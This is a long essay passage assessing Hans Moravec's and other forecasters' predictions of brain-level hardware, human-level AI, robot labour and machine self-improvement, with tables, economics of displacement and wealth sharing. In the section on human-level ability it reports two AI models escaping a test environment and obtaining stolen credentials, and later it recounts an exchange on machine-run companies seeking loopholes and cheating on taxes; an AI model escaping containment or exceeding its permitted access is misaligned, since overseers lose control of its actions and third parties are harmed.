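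Other researchers distrusted such predictions. In *AI: great expectations* (1988), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a cycle in which each new method raised great hopes and then delivered modest results. He did not discuss dates for brain-like hardware, but his view of intelligence is a reason to doubt them. He thought intelligence was "a vast, complex collection of simpler processes" that researchers would have to understand one by one. If so, progress depends on a long series of discoveries, and researchers cannot predict when those will happen from falling hardware prices.

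Brooks listed neural networks as the latest fashion. These networks have since learned many different tasks through one general method, which weakens his argument that researchers must work out each process separately. His warning about timing holds up better, and one of his examples is an early prediction based on computing speed. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley was impressed that computers such as ENIAC could multiply 500 pairs of ten-digit numbers a second, and he imagined machines that would work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists.

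When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he noted that the automatic stenographers and translators now existed. By then a ten-cent chip could multiply about 100,000 times as fast as Berkeley's computers, and the machines that transcribe and translate were a million times faster than the chip, a combined factor of 10¹¹. Berkeley had no way of knowing this factor in 1949. Even someone who did could have placed the machines' arrival anywhere from 2004 to 2037, because the increase takes 55 years at tenfold every five years and 88 years at tenfold every eight.

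### How the forecasts turned out

The price calculated earlier was about a million dollars for a trillion operations a second in 2003. If that price halved every year, Solomonoff's $300,000 would have bought roughly a trillion operations a second in 2005. That equals Moravec's first estimate for the brain, so by this standard Solomonoff's forecast was on time. He was lucky, because his starting price was far too low and his assumed rate of decline far too slow, and the two errors largely cancelled out. If the brain needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure, Solomonoff's budget would not have been enough until about 2015.

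Waltz's $20 million would have bought about 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2012, a hundredth of Schwartz's estimate for the brain but ten times Carlsmith's. Waltz's growth rate was about right, so the shortfall probably comes from his starting figure, which measured the Connection Machine's speed in bits a second on the kinds of calculation he thought brains perform.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
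|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | Brain-level hardware for about a million dollars by 1988 | Ten to fifteen years late by his own brain estimate |
| Jastrow, 1978 | Silicon begins to match the brain in the 1990s | The fastest supercomputer of June 1993 had a seventeenth of the power in Moravec's first estimate, and it was far from compact |
| Jastrow, 1978 | Computers seen as a form of life by about 1993 | Did not happen |
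| Solomonoff, 1985 | Brain-level hardware for several hundred thousand dollars by 2005 | About on time for 10¹² operations a second, ten years late for 10¹⁵ |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Human-level problem solving in several fields, most likely between 1995 and 2023 | Not by 2005, when he expected the hardware to be cheap; his full range runs to 2048 |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Research capacity a hundred times that of human computer scientists by about 2036 | Date not yet reached |
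| Waltz, 1988 | Brain-level hardware for $20 million by 2012 | About a hundred times too slow for 10¹⁸ operations a second, three years early for 10¹⁵ |
| Waltz, 1988 | Intelligent machines well after 2017 | No final date to test |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence by 2023 | No machine surpassed people across the board by then |

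## How the dates moved and how they turned out

Moravec kept revising his forecast for 25 years after the 1978 essay. His date for affordable brain-like hardware moved from 1988 to around 2030, largely because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a large machine. By most measures, processors became fast and cheap enough on time or early. It is harder to say whether human-level ability is on schedule, because readers disagree about what he predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and what should count as human-level.

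### From ten years to forty

The table lists Moravec's main hardware forecasts. Two come from his 2004 account, and the others from texts of the time.

| Forecast made in | Operations per second | Price | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 (recalled in 2004) | 10¹² | A few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | 10¹² | About $1 million | 1988 |
| End of the 1970s (recalled in 2004) | Enough for a brain | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
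| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s |
| 2003 | 10¹⁴ | A personal computer | 2023 to 2033 |

Moravec later recalled that by the end of the 1970s he no longer expected an AI project on the scale of Apollo. He thought a supercomputer could still have the necessary power in about 20 years, if people put as much effort into it as the weapons laboratories put into theirs. But his 1978 essay gives ten years, for a machine that a single institution could afford. He connects the twenty-year forecast with a television programme, so he may have changed his mind soon after *Analog* printed the essay in early 1979. Still, the dated essay is better evidence than his memory 25 years later, and it shows that his forecast did not lengthen as steadily as he remembered.

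By the mid-1980s, Moravec thought even an AI supercomputer was unlikely, so he worked out when ordinary computers would be powerful enough. According to Huxiu, he spent months in libraries finding out how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century, starting with clerks who calculated on paper. He plotted the result as a rising line on a logarithmic chart and added a horizontal line for the brain. The lines crossed about forty years in the future.

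In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that computers capable of ten trillion operations a second would be available for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030, if prices kept falling at the same rate. These dates imply a tenfold fall in price every five years, the same long-run trend as in his 1978 projection.

Ten trillion operations a second for $10 million is the same price-performance as the 1978 target of one trillion for $1 million. The book therefore postponed that target by about 22 years, from 1988 to just before 2010. Moravec's higher estimate of the brain's computing power added another five years. Reducing the budget from a million dollars to a thousand added the last fifteen years, more than a third of the whole delay.

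In 1998 Moravec again raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. At the old rate of progress this would have moved the date back five years, to 2035, but computing power per dollar was by then doubling every year, so he forecast the 2020s. The largest supercomputers were already within a factor of 100 of the brain, and he expected them to pass it within a decade, but he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what millions of people could do. He was waiting for cheap machines because he thought those with human-like abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain".

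Five years later, in *Robots, After All* (2003), Moravec judged personal computers to be 100,000 times too weak and expected them to need another 20 or 30 years. Yearly doubling would close that gap in 17 years, so his estimate left some room for delay. He also made an estimate from evolution, without using prices. Evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and he thought robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, robots would cover the remaining 350 million years to humans in about 35 years, reaching human level in 2038. This estimate works only if robots must develop abilities in the same order as animals did.

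### Whether the hardware arrived on time

Checking these targets requires deciding what counts as an operation. In 2003 Moravec described one instruction as a task like adding two ten-digit numbers. Supercomputer benchmarks use 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about sixteen digits. Makers of graphics chips usually quote speeds for 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven digits. Neural networks often work well with 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to about three digits and which chips can process much faster.

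| Target | Forecast | A machine that met it | Year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ for $10 million | Before 2010 | Virginia Tech cluster, about $6 million | 2004 | 64-bit |
| 10¹³ for $1,000 | By 2030 | Xbox Series X games console, $499 | 2020 | 32-bit |
| 10¹⁴ in a supercomputer | By about 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L | 2005 | 64-bit |
| 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, about $1,000 | 2018 | 16-bit |
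| 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, $1,999 | 2025 | 32-bit |

The two large machines reached these speeds in a benchmark. The speeds of the console and the graphics cards are theoretical maximums, which programs rarely achieve.

Both 1988 targets were too cautious, the second by about ten years. Between the cluster and the console, the price of a given speed fell about tenfold every four years instead of every five, although part of that gain came from the console's use of less precise numbers. Adjusted for inflation, the hardware appears to have arrived even earlier. A thousand dollars in 1988 was worth about $2,100 in 2017, which was enough by then to build a personal computer that exceeded ten trillion operations a second.

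Whether the 1998 target was met is less clear. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, puts $1,000 in 1998 money at about $2,229 today, which covers the list price of an RTX 5090 but not the rest of the computer. The target was met well before the end of the 2020s if the calculations use 16-bit numbers, but no machine near that price comes close with 64-bit numbers.

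The same forecast was wrong about memory. Moravec had estimated that a brain holds 100 million megabytes and expected cheap computers to offer as much. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about a three-thousandth of that. Processor speeds have risen much faster than memory prices have fallen, so his rule of one megabyte per MIPS no longer holds.

### What *Mind Children* predicted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, treats the book as a failed forecast. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues against dating human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), by comparing computers with living things. It opens with an invented conversation, set in 1988, in which Moravec says the book projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts" and a character called Eliezer replies that such a prediction sounds very hard to get right.

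The real Moravec did not write that sentence. In the comments on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the reading uncharitable and probably mistaken. The only source he could find for 2010 was the conditional hardware forecast about a $10 million supercomputer. Based on the surrounding text, he thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error.

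Other readers prefer 2028, because the relevant section of the book is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years". Recent press reports give this date, and some of Moravec's defenders take it as a forecast of intelligent machines, not just of the computers to run them. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked through the book and concluded that the forty years referred to human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer, and that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. He found no more precise date for human-level ability.

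Yudkowsky's reading goes further than the text supports, but it has a logic. If computing power is what AI lacks, a supercomputer as powerful as a brain should be enough to produce it, whatever a personal computer costs. Moravec argued in 1998 that researchers would not get to use such a machine. Yudkowsky objected that by then Moravec had watched ten more years pass and might have been repairing an argument that was starting to look wrong.

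Moravec's 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* makes that less likely. He wrote it only three years after the book, when 2010 was still far off, and he already expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040. A 1995 *Wired* headline, reproduced in Elon University's collection of old predictions, gave his date as 2040. Kokotajlo's reading fits these later statements best.

| Reading of the 1988 forecast | Result by late 2026 |
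|---|---|
| Human-level ability by about 2010 | Wrong |
| Human-level ability by about 2028 | Not yet due |
| Brain-level computing power for $1,000 by 2030 | Right for speed, about ten years early |
| Machines ahead of people in every important way by 2038 | Not yet due |

### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

Yudkowsky argued more generally that a brain and an AI program use computing power so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. This argument does not depend on what Moravec meant by 2010. As an example, Yudkowsky noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The amount of computing power an AI needs also depends on how well its designers understand the problem, so there is no fixed amount that hardware must reach.

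Moravec's estimate partly answers Yudkowsky's objection because it starts from programs that do the same job as the retina. It therefore compares useful work and not just consumption, whereas energy use has no such link to what a brain achieves. But the comparison is only as good as the programs, and in 1988 there were none for most of the brain, so the objection applies in full to those parts.

A joke about AI forecasts, known as Platt's law, says that human-level AI is always thirty years away. Moravec's forecasts fit this badly. In the 1970s he expected human-level AI within ten years, and in 1988 he made the wait much longer. After that, his date hardly moved. He gave 2030 to 2040 in 1991, 2040 in 1995 and "before 2050" in 2003. A forecaster who always predicted a thirty-year wait would have moved the date by twelve years between 1991 and 2003.

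### Moravec's paradox

The 1991 essay is also a good statement of what people now call Moravec's paradox, that reasoning is easier for computers than perceiving and moving. Moravec had already noted this pattern in the 1970s. Carnegie Mellon had recently built two chess computers that ranked among the world's hundred best players, but the best robotic system for finding and moving the physical pieces was complicated and unreliable.

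In 1989 a computer calculated π to more than a billion decimal places. William Shanks, who held the record for doing it by hand, had spent years on 707 places and made a mistake after the 527th. Moravec roughly estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess and proving theorems, and a million times weaker in perception, movement and common sense. He again explained the gap by evolution, noting that abstract thought was perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old.

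Moravec concluded that AI should be built up from robots, and he predicted four generations. Between 2000 and 2010, robots with the abilities of a reptile would carry out fixed programs. By 2020, the second generation would learn from success and failure, as a small mammal does. By 2030, the third would rehearse a task in a simulated kitchen before cooking in a real one, and might be as clever as monkeys. Only the fourth generation, between 2030 and 2040, would reason like people, once engineers combined conventional AI's reasoning programs with a robot that already understood its surroundings.

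Between 1991 and 2003, Moravec's dates for the early generations of robots slipped by at least ten years. By 2003 he expected the first generation "perhaps by 2020", with ten times the computing power he had thought sufficient in 1991, and the second within about 30 years. The final date moved much less, so he was now relying on the last stages to go faster than the early ones.

Robots are still behind even the revised dates. Moravec described the first generation as able to do almost any simple household chore, and no robot on sale can do that. He told his interviewer in 2026 that his current robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s, Huxiu reports. Driverless taxis have done better. According to Brooks (2026), the roboticist who wrote the 1988 column on AI fashions, Waymo served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to double that number in 2026. In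 May 2026, however, it stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents. A taxi's task is also much easier than cooking or repairing things, because it only has to move around without touching anything.

Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can write programs and pass exams. This is partly what Moravec expected; reasoning has stayed ahead of physical skill, as Moravec's paradox says. In *Mind Children* he expected that robots fifty years later would reason far better than people but see and move only about as well.

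But he had counted common sense among the hard things, along with seeing and moving. In 1991 he wrote that AI programs had "no shred" of it, and he expected robots to acquire it by dealing with the physical world. Language models picked up a good deal of it from text, without going through a reptile or monkey stage. Perception also came much sooner than skilled movement, because networks could learn to recognise objects from labelled photographs, while there was no comparable collection of examples of hand movements.

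### What counts as human-level ability

How close machines are to AGI depends on how it is defined. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) quotes two definitions. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Google defines it as a machine that can understand or learn any intellectual task that a person can. OpenAI's definition is based on results and includes physical work, since much valuable work is physical. Google's leaves out physical skill but covers every intellectual task.

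Moravec's standard is harder to meet than either, because he wanted a robot that could replace a person in every essential task, including those that need eyes and hands. A system could meet Google's definition and still be unable to do physical tasks such as making a bed.

The strongest evidence for human-level ability in 2026 comes from work done on computers. OpenAI reported in September that its systems could complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still directed the work. Infobae reported that in July two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, found a weakness in a network and obtained stolen credentials. This takes many steps, each depending on the last, and programs were poor at such work a few years ago.

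In November the blogger jefftk (2026) wrote in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that, because of progress in automating AI research, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. The statistician I. J. Good introduced that term in the 1960s for machines designing ever better machines. If the group is right, the explosion will start a year before the earliest date a fair reader could take from *Mind Children*.

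The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks AI has not yet reached human level. In September he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that machines still struggle with a great many things that smart people can usually do. His first example was not making things up. He added that the best human writers produce novels and articles worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Hardly anyone would pass the second test, but the first is reasonable. An assistant that is brilliant most of the time but occasionally invents a fact needs constant checking, which limits how much work it can take over.

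Marcus was replying to Elon Musk's prediction that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Musk excluded anything that requires "shaping atoms", which leaves out the part of the problem Moravec thought hardest. In April 2024, Musk had predicted AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, and Marcus counts that prediction as a failure. Musk based it on hardware, much as forecasters did in the 1970s. He thought the amount of AI hardware coming into use was growing at least tenfold a year, and he also cited many breakthroughs in software.

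Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and later that year he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030. Some forecasters who take the possibility seriously expect a longer wait. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that transformative AI was probably a decade away, which would be around 2036, close to Moravec's dates from the 1990s. TechRadar thought it safe to say that nobody had reached AGI by Google's definition.

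### On course, or lucky

Moravec thinks events are more or less on course. When Dan Kagan-Kans asked him in 2026 whether his 1988 prediction still held, he answered that it would not take much longer, Infobae reports. Kagan-Kans thought the prediction was on target, even though the estimate for the brain was doubtful and computing power had grown at irregular rates since 1988. Moravec did not claim much foresight, saying that sometimes one just gets lucky, according to Huxiu.

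Gwern once thought the method seemed like numerology and later became one of its best-known defenders. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate". It also has a revised list of questions from the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, including one about which part of the forecast was right by accident.

A good candidate is the amount of computing he thought AI would need. Moravec estimated what it takes to run a mind, while most of the cost of a neural network so far as its makers are concerned comes earlier, in training it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. On the computer that Moravec expected to buy for $1,000 by 2030, this would take

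3 × 10²³ / 10¹³ = 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about a thousand years. Even the factory computers he imagined in 1998 for training robots, a thousand times as powerful, would have needed a year, and GPT-3 was far from human-level.

Moravec also misjudged how much people would spend to develop AI. In 1998 he could not see why anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to develop a single artificial person. Companies have since spent far more than that to train one model, because they can sell its services to millions of customers at once. He had noticed that a trained program can be copied at little cost, but he did not consider how this would affect who would pay to develop one.

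Leaving out training made Moravec's forecast too early, and assuming a budget of $1,000 made it too late. If progress since 2020 does lead to human-level ability around 2030, his date will have been right partly because these two errors cancelled. His more general claim, that AI would advance when researchers had vastly more computing power, did not depend on the errors cancelling.

### Biological anchors

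The most detailed later forecast of this kind deals with both errors. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises her 169-page answer. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By "transformative" she meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

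Moravec asked when someone could afford to run a brain-sized program. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train one:

1. She started from Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second, and multiplied it by ten in case an artificial design was less efficient.
2. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a program, using several comparisons with biology, or "anchors".
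3. She projected how fast computing would become cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount required, and how much the largest project would spend.
4. For each year, she calculated the probability that the largest project could afford the training.

The anchors give very different estimates of the computation needed to train an AI. If training is like bringing up a person, it takes roughly 10²⁴ operations, the number a brain performs in thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) at 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it is more like repeating the whole of evolution, Cotra's estimate is about 10⁴¹. At Moravec's rate of tenfold every five years, a 10¹⁷-fold increase from the lower figure to the higher would take 85 years. Cotra gave most weight to anchors in between, which extrapolate from the amount of training that existing neural networks need as they grow.

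Cotra's method has terms for software and for a growing budget, which Moravec's formula lacks. It also gives probabilities, which reflect how little anyone knows about the size of the task. Yudkowsky still objected to comparing brains and programs, an objection that applies to every anchor, and he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He thus thought the same kind of reasoning had given Moravec a date that was too early and Cotra one that was too late.

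Evidence since 2020 suggests that Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would halve the computing required every two to three years. Gundlach and colleagues examined a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which amounts to a halving every nine months. They found that most of this gain appears only in very large training runs, which are the kind her forecast is about.

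In 2022 Cotra moved her median date forward to about 2040. Ord's decade falls between the dates by which her original report gave a 10% and a 50% chance, while an intelligence explosion in 2027 would come well before the 10% date. Neither outcome would prove her probabilities wrong, because she never ruled out an early date. Moravec's forecasts were easier to refute because he gave single dates.

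## "What then?": the argument that machines would displace people

In the last section of his 1978 essay, Moravec assumed that human-level machines would arrive and asked "What then?" He also assumed that they would have senses and limbs as good as ours, because technology already outdid people in many of these areas.

He made the same argument with a later date in a companion essay. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, compared steps of about 300 million years in the evolution of nervous systems with steps of about thirty years in electronics, and arrived at "truly smart machines by 2010". What he expected to follow does not depend on which date is right. It comes in five steps:

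1. Machines as clever as people will cost far less to make and maintain, so the same resources will put more of them to work.
2. Engineers can specialise them for a task, program them to work tirelessly, and build them for places where keeping people alive is expensive, such as the deep sea and outer space.
3. The machines can work as programmers and engineers on their own designs, so each generation will be smarter and cheaper than the last.
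4. Societies compete much as organisms do, and those that can keep up the fastest expansion dominate sooner or later.
5. People will slow a community down, so communities with more machines per person will grow faster.

Moravec concluded that people would become more and more of a "parasitic drag", and that in the long run the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. He thought this would happen however benevolent the machines were.

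### A shrinking share of a growing population

The ratio of people to machines can approach zero while the number of people rises. Suppose a society has 99 million people and one million machines, so machines make up 1% of the total. The number of machines grows by 20% a year and the number of people by 1%.

| Year | People (millions) | Machines (millions) | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
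| 10 | 109 | 6 | 95% |
| 20 | 121 | 38 | 76% |
| 30 | 133 | 237 | 36% |
| 40 | 147 | 1,470 | 9% |
| 50 | 163 | 9,100 | 1.8% |
| 54 | 169 | 18,871 | 0.9% |

After *t* years there are 99 × (1.01 / 1.2)^*t* people for every machine. Their share falls below 1% when this number reaches 1/99, which happens after

*t* = 2 × log 99 / log (1.2 / 1.01) = 53.3 years.

By then there are about 70% more people than at the start. Moravec allowed for this in the companion essay, writing that humans "will not necessarily become fewer" but that machines would multiply faster. In his 1991 essay, he imagined production moving into space and leaving the Earth as a nature preserve for people, paid for by the machines.

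The argument leads to human extinction only if the population also keeps falling. Even then, a population of eight billion shrinking by 1% a year would take about 2,270 years to reach the last person. A faster decline would need a cause, such as people losing their income or machines taking the land and energy that people live on. People might also choose to give up their bodies, since Moravec thought they could move their minds into computers.

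### Wages and the price of a machine

In 1978, Moravec expected that a human-equivalent machine would cost a year's salary by about 1998. If such a machine ran day and night for five years, it would work 43,800 hours for what an employer pays a person to work about 2,000. Each hour would cost about 1/22 of the human hourly wage, plus electricity and repairs.

Economists have a standard reason, comparative advantage, to doubt that people would then have no work. Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean five rooms. The machine is better at both jobs, but for every hour it spends cleaning, its owner gives up 20 reports. A person could clean the same 10 rooms in two hours, giving up only two reports. An owner with a limited number of machines therefore does best by having them write and hiring people to clean.

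Comparative advantage explains why people would still have useful work to do, but it does not guarantee that they could live on the pay. Once the owner can buy another machine, nobody will pay a person more to clean a room than a machine would cost. In this example the machine cleans twice as fast, so if it costs $10 an hour, a person can earn at most $5. If the machine's cost fell tenfold every five years, Moravec's long-run rate for electronics, that limit would be 50 cents an hour after five years and 5 cents after ten. A robot's body would probably not get cheaper that quickly, because motors, gears and batteries have never fallen in price as fast as chips. But any steady fall in the machine's cost would eventually bring the limit below what a person needs for food and rent.

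In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief expected human labour to lose its importance in production just as horses had in farming, where tractors first reduced the need for them and then ended it. American farms and towns had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about three million by 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, but that work earned less than their feed cost.

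The comparison with horses also weakens the common argument that machines have always created as many jobs as they destroyed. Until the late nineteenth century, machines created work for horses too. Railways took over long-distance transport, but they brought more goods to every station, and horses had to haul them the last few miles. The number of horses kept rising until engines could do that work as well. The effect of machines that could do only part of a worker's job is therefore poor evidence about what happens when machines can do all of it.

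Cheap machines can even raise wages, as long as production still needs people. According to *Who owns the robots rules the world*, an article on the economics of automation, workers can gain from labour-saving technology if the supply of labour is less elastic than the supply of capital, meaning that it responds less to a rise in price. A factory can produce more robots within months, but raising and training a worker takes about twenty years. If every ten robots need one person to supervise them, adding many robots makes supervisors scarce and expensive. Moravec's first premise, that machines are easy to multiply, would then benefit people. But his argument assumes that machines can replace even the supervisors.

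Some jobs may survive because customers want a person to do them, however well a machine performs. Recordings have not replaced live singers, for example, and motor vehicles have not replaced runners. But these jobs depend on customers with money to spend, and if most people lost their wages, most of that money would have to come from another source.

### The record on jobs

Moravec later put a date on this part of the forecast. In a 1995 prediction that Elon University reproduces, he expected that by around 2040 robots could do every job at least as well as people. He thought the last stage would go quickly because a robot could send a skill it had learned to other robots as easily as a program. Thousands or millions of robots could then divide up the work of learning about the world, and together they would soon know more than any one person.

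In *Superhumanism*, the magazine interview in which Moravec made this forecast, Platt described how a company might become automated "from the bottom up", starting with assembly lines, then bookkeeping, product design and planning, and eventually management.

Things have not gone in that order. By 2026 software could write programs and draft documents, but robots still struggled to handle ordinary objects. In Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, the Berkeley roboticist Kenneth Goldberg said that robots could do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but could not tie a shoe or chop vegetables. He pointed out that work from agriculture to zookeeping depends on skilled hands. More than a hundred companies were making humanoid robots, but Goldberg said that hardly any of them were doing useful work.

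The cost premise does not hold for these robots yet either. According to the same article, a panellist at a robotics conference in China argued that using a humanoid robot would cost more than paying a person, especially in countries with low wages. Moravec's claim was about machines as capable as people, so this does not refute it. A robot that needs supervision and can do only a few tasks must be much cheaper than a worker to be worth buying.

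The conference held a debate on whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. About 80% of the 3,000 people in the audience voted no, and the arguments moved more of them to that side. They worked in robotics and knew the machines' limits, so their doubts about Moravec's date deserve some weight, but they were voting on a different question. Robots might be able to do every job by 2040 and still not have replaced most workers by 2050, because of the robots' price, the law or customers' preferences. Software might also replace many office workers without any humanoid robots.

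The evidence on employment so far is mixed. Nautilus cites a November 2025 study that found a 16% decline in certain entry-level jobs since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Amazon and other companies cut large numbers of jobs, citing AI as a reason, and Meta cut 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, to concentrate on AI. A company's explanation is weak evidence, because a firm that wants to save money has reason to present its cuts as progress. The study is better evidence, but it covers only a small part of the labour market.

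On the other side, Goldberg said that AI had not taken many jobs yet and that unemployment in the United States was still about 4%. He credited another panellist, Andra Keay, with observing that the rate had stayed about the same for a hundred years, through the arrival of cars, aeroplanes, computers and mobile phones. That is too strong, since about a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Still, no earlier invention caused a lasting rise, and overall employment can stay steady when hiring falls for some entry-level jobs, if young people find other work.

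Forecasts of how many jobs are at risk have been just as far apart. According to Nautilus, researchers at the University of Oxford put the share at nearly half in 2013, while the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD) later put it as low as 9%. The estimates differ mainly because the Oxford researchers rated whole occupations, while the OECD study looked at the separate tasks in each job. Most jobs include at least some tasks that are hard to automate, but these protect workers only until machines can do them, and Moravec predicted that machines would come to do them all.

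The 2040 forecast is not due yet. Driverless taxis and programs that write code show that machines can take over some jobs that people once thought safe. But Moravec claimed that machines would do every job at least as well as people, so he would be wrong if people remained better at even one kind of work.

### Who would own the machines

People do not need wages if they have another income. Unlike horses, which had no claim on what tractors produced, people can own machines and vote to tax the owners. Several people who expected full automation therefore thought the real problem was how to divide its output.

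In *Peoples' capitalism*, the robotics engineer Albus (1976) proposed a public investment fund as a solution to this displacement. The fund would borrow from the central bank, invest the money in automated industry and pay the profits to every citizen as dividends. Because so much new investment could push up prices, he also wanted the government to make people save part of their income when inflation rose. People would gradually come to live on a share of the robots' output instead of wages. The book came out in the same year as the first version of Moravec's essay, in which Moravec did not discuss ownership.

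In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), AI researcher Nilsson wrote that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil and that people ought to welcome this. He argued that most would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. They still fear automation, he said, because most people get their income from jobs, and many also get their sense of being useful from them. Dividends could replace the income, but a person who receives them may still feel useless.

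When Platt asked in 1995 how an economy could work if nobody earned anything, Moravec gave an answer similar to Albus's. Retired people already live on wealth that industry creates, he said, and fully automated industry would create enough for everyone. Elon University records his prediction that "retirement can begin at birth". Governments would tax companies and pay everyone the money for life.

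The growth example shows how small such a tax could be. If each machine produces as much as one person did at the start, then after 53 years the machines produce about 159 times what all the people originally did. A 1% tax on that would bring in 1.59 times the people's original output. Since there would be 1.69 times as many people, each would receive about 94% of what a person produced at the start. People could therefore make up only 1% of the combined population of people and machines and live about as well as before without working.

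Calculating the tax is easier than getting a government to collect it. Governments now need their citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gives ordinary people some power over them even where elections are weak. A government whose revenue and army came from machines would need its citizens much less. Countries that depend on oil show that this is a real concern, since many have governments that citizens cannot remove. Norway has both oil and a strong democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. This suggests that people should establish their claim on what the machines produce while their labour is still valuable.

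Platt also objected that the machines running the companies would compete with each other, so they might look for loopholes in their instructions or cheat on their taxes, as businesses do now. Moravec admitted that "a rogue corporation" was always possible. He wanted law-abiding companies to suppress rogues economically, or physically if necessary, and laws that would break up any company that became dangerously large. Platt replied that this was a second set of rules to repair the failures of the first, and that the whole system still looked unstable. Moravec agreed that it was unstable, and he thought writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

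This answer changes the 1978 argument considerably. If well-written laws can keep the machines working for people, displacement depends on how well lawmakers and programmers do their jobs, as well as on cost and competition.

### Machines as their own engineers

Moravec thought the machines' most significant advantage was their ability to redesign themselves. He argued that human-level ability would be only a stage, because nothing suggests that it is an upper limit. He asked what a really big computer would be like once a pocket calculator could out-think a person.

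Part of this was already happening in 1978, when Moravec reported that engineers designed most new computers, and all new chips, with the help of other computers. Programs drew the pattern of a chip from a circuit diagram and checked designs for errors. He expected these tools to improve as computers did, making even more complicated chips possible.

Design tools have improved enormously over almost fifty years, but they have not produced runaway progress. The fall in the cost of computing that Coyle and Hampton traced slowed in the mid-2010s. Part of each improvement in the tools went into solving problems that had become harder. Better tools may well have kept progress going for longer than people could have managed alone.

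The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose each generation of machines designs a successor that is 20% better at design. The tenth successor will then be more than six times as good as the original. If each gain is instead half as large as the last (20%, 10%, 5% and so on), the machines will never become 50% better than the original. Moravec assumed something like the first case, as Solomonoff did in the equations that ended in infinity, but neither had a way to measure the rate.

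Machines also have to take over nearly all of the work before the loop can run without people. If they did half of a research project instantly, the project would take half as long, because people would still need the same time for the rest. If they did 90%, it would take a tenth of the time, but its speed would still depend on how fast people worked. The systems that OpenAI described in September 2026 are an example, because people still directed their work.

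Machines that did all the thinking would still need hardware. If better algorithms bring gains only with ever more computation, as Gundlach and colleagues found, even a brilliant machine researcher would soon need more chips and electricity. A new chip factory takes years to build, and faster thinking alone would not speed up the physical work of building and equipping it. Moravec's robots could eventually do this work too, but then the machines' self-improvement would have to wait for capable robots as well as clever programs.

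None of this rules out a self-sustaining loop. The AI Futures Project expects one to start in 2027, so the question may be settled soon. As of late 2026, however, people had tested only the weaker claim that computers can help improve computers, which was already true before Moravec wrote. His stronger claim was about machines that do the whole job themselves, and none exist yet.

### Factories in space

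People need air, pressure, food and protection from radiation, so Moravec thought machines would have their greatest advantage in space. He compared Apollo, which put twelve people on the Moon for $40 billion, with Viking, which put two landers on Mars for $1 billion. He admitted that the landers were much less capable than astronauts, but argued that if they had been as capable, their several years on Mars would have taught us far more about it than Apollo did about the Moon.

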